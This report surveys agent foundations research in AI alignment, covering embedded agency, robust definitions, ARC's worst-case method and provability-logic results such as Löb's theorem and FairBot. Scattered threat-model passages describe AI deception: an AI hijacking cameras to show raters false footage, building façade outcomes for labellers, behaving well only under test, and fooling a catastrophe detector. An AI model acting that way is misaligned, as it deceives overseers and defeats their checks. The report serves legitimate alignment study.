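# Agent Foundations in AI Alignment: Its Mathematical Methods and How They Are Judged

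## What agent foundations research is and what it tries to produce

Agent foundations is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) safety research. Its researchers look for mathematical definitions of things such as agents, goals, concepts and self-reference, and try to prove theorems about them. They hope this work will one day help engineers design or check very capable AI systems with a real understanding of how those systems work. The field is small, and much of its work appears first on internet forums and may never reach a journal.

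Agent foundations is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Iliad, an organisation that runs conferences and courses on the mathematics of alignment, divides the problem into two parts in its April 2026 course materials. The first is choosing a target, which describes how an AI system should ideally behave, and the second is the technical problem of getting a real system to match it. At present developers mostly train large neural networks on examples and feedback, then test the results. Tests cover only the situations that the testers thought of, and a capable system with goals of its own might behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Agent foundations researchers work on the technical problem, but they want to understand what it means for a system to have a goal before they ask whether it has the right one.

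In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2023) compares the theory he hopes for with Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies, and with the Church–Turing thesis, which equates the procedures a person could carry out step by step with those a simple abstract computer can carry out. Altair says most sciences rely heavily on experiments and prototypes. Theory may be unusually important for AI because people may not get a second chance to build a powerful system safely. Altair uses proofs to understand how systems behave and does not expect to prove any AI safe. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who leads a small research group, has the more ambitious goal of formally proving that particular alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions.

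### A robot inside the building it predicts

An agent is a system that takes in information and acts in ways that people can describe as pursuing goals. For example, a caretaker robot in an office building reads the thermometers and opens and closes the vents to keep the rooms comfortable at low cost.

The robot's utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. A day with every room at 20 degrees might get 10, and a day with a burst pipe −100. Its prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before it sees the evidence, such as 70% that the boiler works and 30% that it has a fault. Suppose the robot then finds a cold radiator. If it expects a cold radiator 10% of the time with a working boiler and 80% of the time with a faulty one, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a fault from 30% to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. The robot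 then calculates the expected utility of each action and takes the action with the highest.

This textbook procedure works as long as the robot stands outside the building and controls it through a cable. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such an agent "dualistic" and compare it to a person playing a video game, who sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and never appears in the game. Their leading example is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealised model of an agent with unlimited computing power. The caretaker robot, by contrast, is an embedded agent, which means that it is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, and can be changed by it.

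Several parts of the procedure then fail. Suppose the robot's memory holds n bits and an exact description of everything else in the building takes m bits. The building, including the robot, can be in 2^(n+m) states, but n bits of memory can represent only 2^n of them. Bayesian reasoning requires even more memory, because it starts with a collection of complete descriptions and rules them out one by one. The robot has to use rough models, such as "the third floor warms up slowly", which are all false in detail.

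The robot's predictions also change the events they predict. If it posts a forecast that the lift will be full at noon, people take the stairs. Demski and Garrabrant give a harder case, in which a mapmaker must draw the route of an unfinished road, but the builders read the map and deliberately build a different route.

Choice poses another problem. The robot's decision about a vent is also a fact about the building, and a robot that knows itself well enough may already know that it will leave the vent shut. It then assigns probability zero to opening the vent. To calculate the expected utility of opening it, the robot must divide by that probability, which gives 0/0. There is no generally accepted formal account of what it means for the robot to imagine opening the vent anyway.

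### Four groups of problems

Demski and Garrabrant sort these difficulties into four groups, but warn that the groups overlap because they all arise from the agent being embedded in its environment.

In agent foundations, decision theory concerns how an agent can choose well when its choice is part of the world it models. Open problems include how the agent should reason about an action it can prove it will not take, and how it should act in a world that contains copies of it or reliable predictions of what it will do.

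Embedded world-models are models that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world. Such an agent has to learn even though no hypothesis in its prior is exactly true, and to reason without knowing all the consequences of its beliefs.

Robust delegation is the problem of how an agent can build, or become, a more capable successor that still serves the original goals. People who build an advanced AI face this problem, and so does an AI that rewrites its own code.

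Subsystem alignment concerns conflict among an agent's parts. For example, a search through a rich enough space of programs may find one that pursues its own goal, and that goal may match the intended one only in the cases tested during the search.

Demski and Garrabrant present the whole subject as a puzzle about how reasoning inside a world can work, and hope that solving it will help later developers analyse what they have built. They reject the idea that each item on this list is a future accident that a matching theorem would prevent. For example, they do not picture a real AI system going wrong because it is "bad at counterfactuals".

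### From one institute to several groups

"Embedded Agency" describes its four groups of problems as largely a rearrangement of the "Agent Foundations" technical agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, where Demski and Garrabrant were working. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein had drawn up that agenda in the mid-2010s. In the same years, MIRI's researchers and their collaborators wrote some of the field's best-known technical papers, including a 2016 paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. The full text of "Embedded Agency" appeared in November 2018 on LessWrong, an online forum whose *Agent Foundations* index is still the closest thing the field has to a running bibliography.

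Agent foundations work had spread beyond MIRI by the time MIRI changed its strategy in 2024 and Demski announced a departure from it. Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), uses the mathematics of machine learning to build a theory of agents. Kosoy names one other member, Alex Appel, and reports that the group spent about $400,000 in a year. According to ALTER (2026), an Israeli policy organisation that gives CORAL some administrative support, the group has funding until about the end of 2027. Dovetail, which Altair leads with Alfred Harwood, recruited in 2025 for a team of roughly four to six other people. It has also sought mathematicians with no background in AI safety, advertising in an April bulletin of the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026). Iliad hosts most of the field's meetings. It planned a five-day conference for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon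 University in March 2026 and a larger one, for 150 to 200, in Berkeley that August, and it has published proceedings.

The newest group is AIXI Labs, which studies variants of Hutter's model and tries to apply the results to agents built on language models. Its core team is Cole Wyeth, Aram Ebtekar and Hutter. The group has close ties to universities. Wyeth describes himself on LessWrong as a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, and he and Hutter both lectured in a programme on the mathematics of AI safety that the University of Sydney ran in November 2025.

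The British government now helps fund much of this research. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency has paid for work at Dovetail and CORAL, and the UK AI Security Institute supports CORAL and AIXI Labs.

The field remains very small. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists three full-time staff on Kosoy's agenda. It estimates that between one and ten people work on "tiling agents", the study of agents that keep their goals as they modify themselves, and the same number on "natural abstractions", a theory of which concepts different minds will share. By comparison, it estimates that more than 500 people work on routinely adjusting models by training on their outputs. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so these figures are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

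The few people in the field also do not agree on a doctrine. In *About this wiki*, Altair calls the field "pre-paradigmatic" and says there are very few statements about it that most of its researchers would accept without changes.

### Definitions, theorems and design rules

Arb Research describes the route from theory to safety roughly as understanding what agents and optimisation are, finding out what is impossible and what conditions any aligned system must satisfy, and then designing systems accordingly. This work yields three kinds of product.

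A definition turns an informal concept into a mathematical object. One example from Iliad's course is the natural latent. A latent variable is a quantity that is not directly observed but is used to explain patterns among observed quantities. Suppose the caretaker robot reads thermometers in two rooms that share a boiler. The boiler's setting is a natural latent for the two readings if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that once the robot knows the setting, neither reading gives further information about the other. The second, redundancy, is that the robot could work out the setting from either reading alone. The hope is that a human and an AI would arrive at the same concepts if those concepts meet both conditions, so that people could refer to them when specifying a goal.

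A theorem states what follows from given assumptions. For example, suppose the robot starts with probability 1/8 on the hypothesis h that the boiler runs on a timer, and let h(e) be the probability that h gives to a sequence of evidence e. The robot's own probability for e is an average over all its hypotheses, so it is at least (1/8) × h(e). Taking logarithms to base 2 shows that the robot's total prediction error, measured in bits, exceeds that of h by at most 3, however long the sequence is. This bound holds even if every hypothesis is false, but it covers only predictions. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, a robot that lacks the true hypothesis may still have badly calibrated probabilities or a wrong picture of what causes what.

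Some theorems show what is impossible. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) set up a game with three players: an attacker and a defender, each with limited computing power or information, and a less constrained AI that gives advice publicly. They prove a fundamental tradeoff in giving public advice that helps the defender. Knowing this early helps a designer distinguish a limit of the situation from a fault in a particular product.

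A design rule is an instruction that someone could follow when building a system. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the quantilizer, a rule Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 for an agent whose estimates nobody fully trusts. Suppose a robot chooses a building's heating plan, and it overstates the savings by £2 on average across the plans human caretakers usually use. If it always picks the plan with the highest estimate, it may pick the one with the worst overstatement. Under Taylor's rule, it chooses at random among the best-looking fraction f of the usual plans. In the worst case all the overstatement is in that fraction, so the expected overstatement is at most £2 / f, or £20 for the top 10%. An owner who can tolerate only £8 sets f to 2/8 and lets the robot choose from the top quarter.

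The arithmetic is sound, but Demski and Garrabrant question where the trusted range of plans comes from and how anyone would estimate the average error. They also see no special reason for a quantilizer to keep following the rule once it can modify itself.

### Four standards of judgement

These doubts are not about the proof. In much of the disagreement about agent foundations, one side likewise defends a theorem while the other attacks something else. This report therefore distinguishes four standards. Correctness means the theorem follows from its assumptions. Conceptual fit means the formal object captures the informal concept it was meant to. Empirical fit means real systems satisfy the assumptions closely enough for the conclusion to hold of them. Usefulness means the result changes what someone can do to make AI systems safer. This division is the report's own, and the field has no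 agreed scheme of this kind, though Altair asks for something close to each standard when describing a good result.

A small example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a perfect caretaker is defined as a robot that holds an exact model of every state the building could be in, calculates the expected utility of every possible plan, and carries out the plan with the highest. We can then prove that no robot with the same prior and the same available plans has a higher expected utility. The proof takes one line, because the highest number on a list is at least as high as every other number on it.

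So the theorem is correct. Its conceptual fit is poor if the aim was to define good choice for a robot inside the building, because the planner surveys the building from outside and the model leaves out the planner's own calculations. Its empirical fit is poor because no robot has the memory the planner needs. It isn't useful either, because an engineer learns nothing new from the proof about what to build or test. Demski and Garrabrant make the same complaint about a real result, that AIXI earns the maximum expected reward if the environment comes from the probability distribution AIXI assumes. They call this "fairly trivial", since it is close to being AIXI's definition.

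Real disputes can often be classified in the same way. AIXI Labs believes that AI agents that learn from rewards over long periods will come to resemble some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, but admits that the claim needs more rigour. One reader of its announcement replied that a theorist can plausibly define a series of agents that converges on something like AIXI, but saw little reason to expect this of the systems companies train. This objection is about empirical fit, and further proofs about AIXI alone would not settle it. Google DeepMind's objection is about usefulness. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2025) leave agent foundations out of the company's plan because they are not yet confident that it will add value, but say they would take it up given enough evidence.

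A piece of theory can have value even if it fails on empirical fit. Demski and Garrabrant defend this point with an imagined argument between a theorist and a programmer. The programmer complains that nobody could ever run the theorist's model. The theorist replies that the model is meant to explain something that will also appear in programs people can run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist, with one reservation. Sometimes the unlimited computing power that makes a model impossible to run also removes what the model was supposed to explain. For example, a robot large enough to hold the whole building in its memory no longer has the caretaker's problem.

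## Turning an informal question into a mathematical one

The theorem about the perfect caretaker failed because of its definition, not its proof. To avoid this kind of failure, researchers in agent foundations put much of their effort into choosing the mathematical question. They have no official procedure, but much of their work goes through the same stages. A researcher picks a puzzling phenomenon, builds an idealised model of it, finds where standard theory gives no answer or a wrong one, and writes down the conditions a good answer must satisfy. The researcher then proposes a definition and looks for cases where it fails.

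### From a radio leak to a definition

John Wentworth (2022) gives a simple example in *Why Agent Foundations?*. Engineers design secure equipment so that the radio signal it leaks has zero correlation with its internal signals. An adversary later uses more elaborate statistics to work out the internal signals from the radio signal. The question is what the engineers should have required instead of zero correlation.

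The next stage is to build an idealised model, a mathematical description that omits real limits to isolate one problem. Suppose the caretaker robot turns a heating valve down (X = −1), leaves it alone (X = 0) or turns it up (X = 1), with equal probability. The valve's motor gives off a burst of radio noise whenever it runs, in either direction, so a burglar outside with a receiver picks up Y = X². The model leaves out distance, interference and the time the burglar needs for calculations.

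The standard measure, correlation, gives the wrong answer here. It measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and it is zero whenever the average of XY equals the average of X times the average of Y. X averages 0, and so does XY, which equals X³, so the correlation is zero. But a burglar who hears nothing knows the valve stayed still, and one who hears a burst can rule out one of the three possibilities.

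Before looking for a better measure, a researcher writes down desiderata, the properties that the definition must have. A measure of leakage should be zero only if no analysis of the signal would improve the burglar's guess. It should also stay the same if an engineer numbers the valve positions in a different order. Correlation doesn't meet this requirement either, because it is no longer zero if "down" is 1, "up" is 2 and "still" is 3.

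Mutual information has both properties. It compares how often each pair of values occurs, p(x,y), with how often it would occur if the two quantities were independent, p(x)p(y):

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log₂[ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ]

| X | Y | p(x,y) | p(x)p(y) | log₂ of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0.585 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1.585 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0.585 |

The weighted sum is (0.585 + 1.585 + 0.585) / 3, or about 0.92 bits. The burglar started with log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of uncertainty about the valve, so the signal removes more than half of it. Mutual information is zero only when every pair of values occurs exactly as often as it would if the signal and the valve were independent. Hearing the signal then leaves the burglar's probabilities unchanged, and no calculation on the signal can help.

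The last stage is to look for cases where the definition fails. One reader of Wentworth's post tried this by adding a second source of information. Suppose the robot stores a secret bit, its electricity use is a random bit, and its radio signal is 1 when those two bits differ and 0 when they match. Neither the radio signal nor the electricity use alone has any mutual information with the secret, but a burglar who observes both can work out the secret exactly. The definition still works, but the engineers must apply it to everything the burglar can observe, taken together.

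### Why the first model has unlimited computing power

The model assumes that the burglar can do any calculation instantly. Agent foundations researchers often start with this assumption because it separates what the right answer is from whether anyone can calculate it. Faster hardware will not solve a problem that remains even with unlimited computing power. One such problem is the 0/0 the robot gets when it conditions on opening a vent it knows it will leave shut.

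But leaving out the limit on computing can hide things that matter. Suppose the robot sends its logs to its owner with public-key encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key but lets only the owner decrypt it. A burglar with unlimited time could encrypt every possible log in every possible way until one matched the intercepted message, so by the measure of mutual information, the whole log has leaked. In practice the search would take far too long, and the encryption's security depends on that. A definition of secrecy that covers this case has to include the limit on computing.

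In a model with unlimited computing power, a theorem can also prove that something exists without showing whether anyone could find it. This problem comes up in the Alignment Research Center's current work, described below.

### The argument for robust definitions

Wentworth uses the radio leak to answer people who think every measure is an imperfect stand-in that will eventually fail. The argument starts with a deliberately simple alignment plan in which people label outcomes as good or bad, and developers train an AI to bring about the good ones.

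The first premise is that this plan will leave small errors. People will label some bad outcomes as good because they look good. The AI may also learn a goal that fits the labels during training but not elsewhere. Wentworth compares this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, yet humans use condoms.

The second premise is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Wentworth illustrates it with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the number of nails, the factory made tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight, it made nails like lumps of steel. A tonne of steel makes 100,000 ten-gram nails or a million one-gram tacks, so a manager paid by the nail earns ten times as much for making tacks.

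The third premise is that powerful AI will put much more optimisation pressure on its targets than a factory manager does, meaning that it will search much harder for outcomes that score well on a given measure. A little optimisation pressure produces restaurant food that photographs well but tastes mediocre. Wentworth suggests that enough of it might lead an AI to build a world that is only a façade, made to look wonderful to the people labelling it.

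The fourth premise is that some formal definitions keep matching their concepts under strong optimisation pressure. Mutual information is the example. If the leaked signal has zero mutual information with the inner signals, a cleverer adversary still can't use it to learn anything about them. Wentworth calls such a definition a "True Name". A plainer term is "robust definition".

The argument also needs a fifth premise, that people are unlikely to make powerful AI safe without robust definitions. Wentworth admits that people sometimes succeed without them by luck. Markets and reputations gave buyers decent nails long before economists had the mathematics to explain why, and one-time pads, a method of encryption, seemed secure before anyone could prove it. But people also got markets and encryption badly wrong many times, and both errors in the labelling plan look harmless at first. Wentworth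 says there is plenty of further evidence against relying on luck but leaves it for another post. The fifth premise is therefore the least supported part of the argument as written.

Wentworth concludes that researchers should look for robust definitions of human values, of something that reliably points to them, or of a substitute such as corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction). Robust definitions of "goal" and "optimiser" would also let people check whether a trained system has a goal they never intended.

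The search for a mathematical definition soon leads to more basic concepts. In a dialogue by Wentworth, a philosopher describes two people who both want an apple, and an alignment researcher asks what "want" means mathematically. The philosopher suggests a utility function. The researcher asks what its inputs are, and they turn out to be variables in each person's model of the world. The researcher then asks what makes one of those variables stand for a real apple. This is now a question about world models and abstraction, which Wentworth studies in his research on natural latents.

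### Objections and replies

Several readers replied that nobody can achieve zero mutual information, or even confirm it. Two unrelated fair coins, each tossed three times, might both land heads, heads, tails. The mutual information calculated from those tosses is 0.92 bits, the same as for the leaky valve. Real equipment also slightly influences almost everything around it.

Wentworth answers that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. Suppose the robot's estimate of a heating plan's comfort is always within 1 point of the true score. If the best plan truly scores 50, the robot gives it at least 49. Any plan it chooses instead must also have an estimate of at least 49, so its true score is at least 48. The robot therefore loses at most 2 points, however hard it searches. Now suppose the estimate is exactly right for all but one of a million plans, and gives that one 100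 points when it deserves 0. The average error is tiny, but the robot will choose that plan. A definition with small errors everywhere can therefore still be safe to optimise, as long as none of its errors is large.

The objector was not satisfied, because a finite set of measurements cannot guarantee even approximately zero mutual information. Wentworth compared this to the halting problem. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, but programmers still write software that avoids infinite loops. The objector pointed out that programmers can read their code, while nobody has a complete description of a physical device.

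The condition on mutual information protects the engineers against an adversary who finds a new way to analyse a signal they already know about. It doesn't protect them against the use of a signal they have missed, such as vibrations in the casing. The condition holds however hard the adversary tries, but the security of the equipment also depends on how complete the engineers' list of signals is.

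Another objection is that the most important concepts may be too messy to have robust definitions. Human preferences come from a lifetime of experience, conflict with one another and sometimes concern things that do not exist, such as ghosts. An AI that follows a person's present preferences inherits these conflicts, while one that aims for the person's later approval has a reason to brainwash them. Wentworth replies that the value of a nail is also complicated, but a competitive market with reputations is a simple mechanism that tracks it, and economists know when that mechanism fails. The example shows that a simple mechanism can track a complicated value, but it does not provide one for human values. One critic also noted that the market works only while factory owners are not too clever.

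A precise definition may also capture the wrong thing. One sceptic gave the example of tiling agents, the theory of agents that build successors they can trust. The sceptic accepts that the theory describes exactly how an agent proves things about its successor, but doubts that anyone needs such proofs. The sceptic also asked what the robust definition of a crab would be. A defender replied that this is probably a bad question, and that much of the work is finding a better one, such as how crab-like creatures use abstractions to pursue their goals.

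Defenders also point out that heat, force and probability were vague ideas before people found good definitions. These examples show that early vagueness is weak evidence against a concept. But a list of successes gives little idea of how often the search for a definition fails.

### Rejecting an algorithm on paper

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in California, built a research method around the last stage of the procedure, trying to break the proposal. Its researchers propose an algorithm for training an aligned AI and then look for any plausible story in which it fails. One such story is enough to reject the algorithm, even if the story is unlikely to come true and nobody has built the algorithm.

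Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, explained the method in 2021 with a series of examples. In the simplest, an AI learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video they would rate highest. In Christiano's failure story, the AI understands the world better than its raters and finds a plan that takes control of the cameras to show people pleasant but false footage. Christiano did not know whether this would happen in practice, but he saw no contradiction in the story and moved on to other algorithms.

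A failure story can turn out to be impossible. Christiano considered an algorithm that looks for models of the world that people can understand, and imagined it going wrong because the AI simulates everything atom by atom. But the computer would then have to simulate itself along with the rest of the world, which is impossible for the same reason that an embedded agent can't fully model its world. This removed the objection to the algorithm until Christiano found a more realistic story, in which the AI uses rough models that are still alien to people.

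The process ends well if the researchers either reach a precise algorithm that they cannot break, which they would then build and test, or combine their failure stories into an explanation of why the problem has no solution. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding such an algorithm at 25% to 50%. The algorithm could still fail in a way nobody had thought of, and Christiano expected to need much more practical work than theory afterwards.

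ARC acknowledges that its method may completely miss approaches that take advantage of structure in realistic AI models, but the method lets researchers consider many ideas quickly. It is also hard to decide what counts as a plausible story, because nobody can write down every detail of a story about the world. By contrast, a computer scientist who claims that an algorithm is slow on some network of points can write down the whole network. Christiano cites the precedent of early cryptography, in which researchers, before they had formal definitions of security, told stories about how someone might learn a secret.

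The method led ARC to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI to report what it knows but does not show in its outputs. For example, an AI that predicts security footage might predict a normal picture after a burglar has tampered with the camera, even though it has information that something is wrong. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes the idea as philosophically sensible but reports difficulty turning it into experiments on current models.

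### How ARC works now

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still had the "any plausible story" rule on its homepage in June 2026, but since 2025 its researchers have worked towards a more measurable goal. They want to estimate how often a neural network will do something catastrophic, and to do so more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple case. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a chance of one in a million. Anyone who knows this can measure the three chances with about three million samples, then multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing alone would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

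ARC's attempt to make this goal precise is a good example of proposing, breaking and repairing a definition. The first version of its "matching sampling principle" was roughly that every network has a short explanation of its structure, which an estimator can use to predict the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same time. ARC then found a loophole, because the "explanation" could simply state the average output. In the repaired version, the network has an extra input, and the estimator must do well on average over random values of it. A short explanation has no room to list a separate answer for each value.

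The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which means that it cannot assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose its initial estimate of the average output is 0, and it then checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator reports 100/2ⁿ until it has an explanation that covers the other inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) still described it through examples.

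Unlimited computing power causes trouble here as well. The cleanest version of the principle guarantees only that a suitable explanation exists, which ARC points out is of little use if nobody can find it. Its researchers have therefore written another version, in which an algorithm must find the explanation in roughly the time it took to train the network. *Returning to ARC* (2026) announced Christiano's return as executive director. In it, Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. Christiano puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

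ARC's researchers still look for ways their plans could fail. For example, most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible inspection reveals more than its inputs and outputs. ARC's analysis would fail on a network scrambled this way, so ARC now plans to watch the network's structure form during training. *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025) also directs readers to a series of objections by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher.

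ARC no longer relies on stories alone to find flaws in its proposals. Current proposals can also fail by performing worse than a benchmark. ARC's researchers have an algorithm that beats random sampling at estimating the average output of simple networks with random weights, and in May 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve on its methods.

Some of ARC's questions still have no mathematical form. One is how to detect that a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, and Winer reports that nobody has turned this into a well-defined conjecture. Another is what the AI should be aligned to, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the agenda. A reader of *Returning to ARC* objected that alignment theorists often put the hard part into an abstraction, such as a "catastrophe detector", and then reason rigorously about the rest. ARC's proposal uses such a detector, and its researchers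 acknowledge that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it.

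## Using logic and computability: agents that reason about themselves

Suppose the caretaker robot can rewrite its own program. Before it installs a new version, it should check that the new version will still look after the building, and the strictest check is a mathematical proof. Since the 1930s, logicians have studied what a proof system can prove about itself. Agent foundations researchers used these logicians' tools and found that the most obvious plan for a self-improving robot fails, but some others work.

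### What a proof system cannot prove about itself

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard list of axioms about whole numbers. It can express statements about programs and proofs, because both are finite strings of symbols and a number can encode any such string. The notation ⊢ φ means that PA proves the statement φ. □φ stands for the arithmetical sentence that a PA proof of φ exists, and ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥ then means that PA is consistent.

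Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if PA is consistent, PA does not prove ¬□⊥. Likewise, no consistent extension of PA whose axioms a computer can list proves its own consistency.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general. It concerns sentences of the form □φ → φ, or "if PA proves φ, then φ is true". Anyone who trusts PA would accept every such sentence. But Löb showed that:

if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

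PA can therefore prove □φ → φ, the statement that φ is true if PA proves it, only if PA can prove φ itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) explains the danger using a conjecture that is false, though nobody knows it. If PA proved □φ → φ for that conjecture, it would also prove the false conjecture.

Gödel's theorem follows when φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove a contradiction.

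The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that means "if PA proves this sentence, then φ". The diagonal lemma, a standard result, guarantees that PA contains such a sentence.

| | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | the choice of ψ |
| 2 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | line 1, and PA can join proofs together |
| 3 | □ψ → □□ψ | PA can check that a proof is a proof |
| 4 | □ψ → □φ | lines 2 and 3 |
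| 5 | □ψ → φ | line 4 and the assumption □φ → φ |
| 6 | ψ | lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ | PA can check the proof of line 6 |
| 8 | φ | lines 5 and 7 |

### Robots that build robots

Let Safe(a) mean that plan a never overheats a room, and suppose the robot carries out a plan a only if PA proves Safe(a). The robot now considers building a successor with faster hardware that follows the same rule. The robot cannot list the successor's future plans, because the purpose of building the successor is to find better plans.

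The robot can prove from the successor's program that the successor will carry out plan a only if □Safe(a) holds. To approve the successor, the robot has to conclude Safe(a) from this, so it must prove □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every plan. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this implication for a given plan only if it proves that the plan is safe. Some plans are unsafe, and if PA proves only truths, it cannot prove that they are safe. The robot therefore cannot prove the implication for every plan, so it has to reject a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

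Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI described this obstacle in 2013. The name "tiling agents" refers to the endlessly repeating pattern that would form if each agent could approve a successor like itself.

A stronger proof system avoids the obstacle for a limited number of successors. Let PA+1 be PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the extra axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. A robot that uses PA+1 can approve a successor that uses PA. If a plan with a PA safety proof overheated a room, PA could also prove the overheating by calculating each step, so PA would be inconsistent, which the extra axiom in PA+1 rules out. But the successor has a weaker proof system than the robot that built it. A robot that starts with PA+10 can have a line of ten successors, and the last, which uses PA, cannot approve another.

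Two posts on LessWrong returned to the problem in 2025. In James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result*, from May, the robot only has to prove that there will be safety proofs in the future, rather than prove safety directly. This is easy in the example, because the successor's rule already guarantees □Safe(a) for every plan it carries out. An engineer who trusts PA can then conclude that the plans are safe, but the robot still cannot.

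Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb*, from November, concerns a relative of Löb's theorem known as Payor's lemma:

if ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → φ, then ⊢ φ.

PA proves φ → (□φ → φ) for any statement φ, so it also proves □φ → □(□φ → φ). Together with the assumption, this gives □φ → φ. Because PA proves □φ → φ, it also proves □(□φ → φ), and the assumption then gives φ.

This proof needs no self-referring sentence, and it never combines two beliefs into a third. That could matter for agents that rely on confidence instead of proof. Someone who is 90% sure of φ and 90% sure that φ implies χ may be only 80% sure of χ, so the proof of Löb's theorem fails if □ means "at least 90% sure". Payor's argument requires only that a statement is at least as probable as anything that provably implies it. Both posts are short. The site's index shows ten comments on the two in total, so few people have examined them in public.

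### Two programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem can also help agents. Suppose two robots in neighbouring buildings share a heating main. Each can limit its use (cooperate) or take all the heat it wants (defect), and the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. The first number in each cell is the first robot's payoff.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
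| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each robot does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the standard prediction is that both defect and get 1. But suppose each robot can read the other's program before it chooses. Economists in the 1980s described a program for this game that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither owner would gain by submitting a different one. Two copies of the 1980s program form such a pair, but if one owner adds even a harmless comment to the code, both robots defect. If the robots instead simulate each other, the simulations never end.

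Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play each other, each one's choice depends on the other's, so it seems that neither could ever reach a result. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do in a version of this problem, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument.

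The two FairBots cooperate. Let A mean "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B mean "the second cooperates with the first".

| | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B | the second robot's program |
| 2 | □B → A | the first robot's program |
| 3 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | a proof of both statements yields a proof of each |
| 5 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | lines 3 and 4 |
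| 6 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem |

PA proves A and B, so each robot's search succeeds and both robots cooperate. The result depends on what the robots try to prove. If each robot instead cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, both defect, even though this rule sounds friendlier. The proof is the same six lines with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

If PA proves only truths, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. However, it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, giving up the point it would gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues see this as a real fault, since many things that are not agents can look like unconditional cooperators. Their example is a cold virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, though nobody owes it cooperation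 in return.

The second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators. It needs PA+1 to verify that FairBot defects against a constant defector. FairBot does so only if PA has no proof that the defector cooperates. An inconsistent PA would prove even that, so the argument requires PA to be consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, but PA+1 includes that consistency as an axiom.

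The mathematics comes from provability logic, which treats □ as an operator with its own rules. Its fixed-point theorems determine how any two programs of this kind will act toward each other, and two of the researchers wrote software that calculates the outcomes. Vladimir Slepnev had found the FairBot result earlier, in an unpublished draft. A version of the 2014 paper appeared at a workshop of AAAI, a large AI conference.

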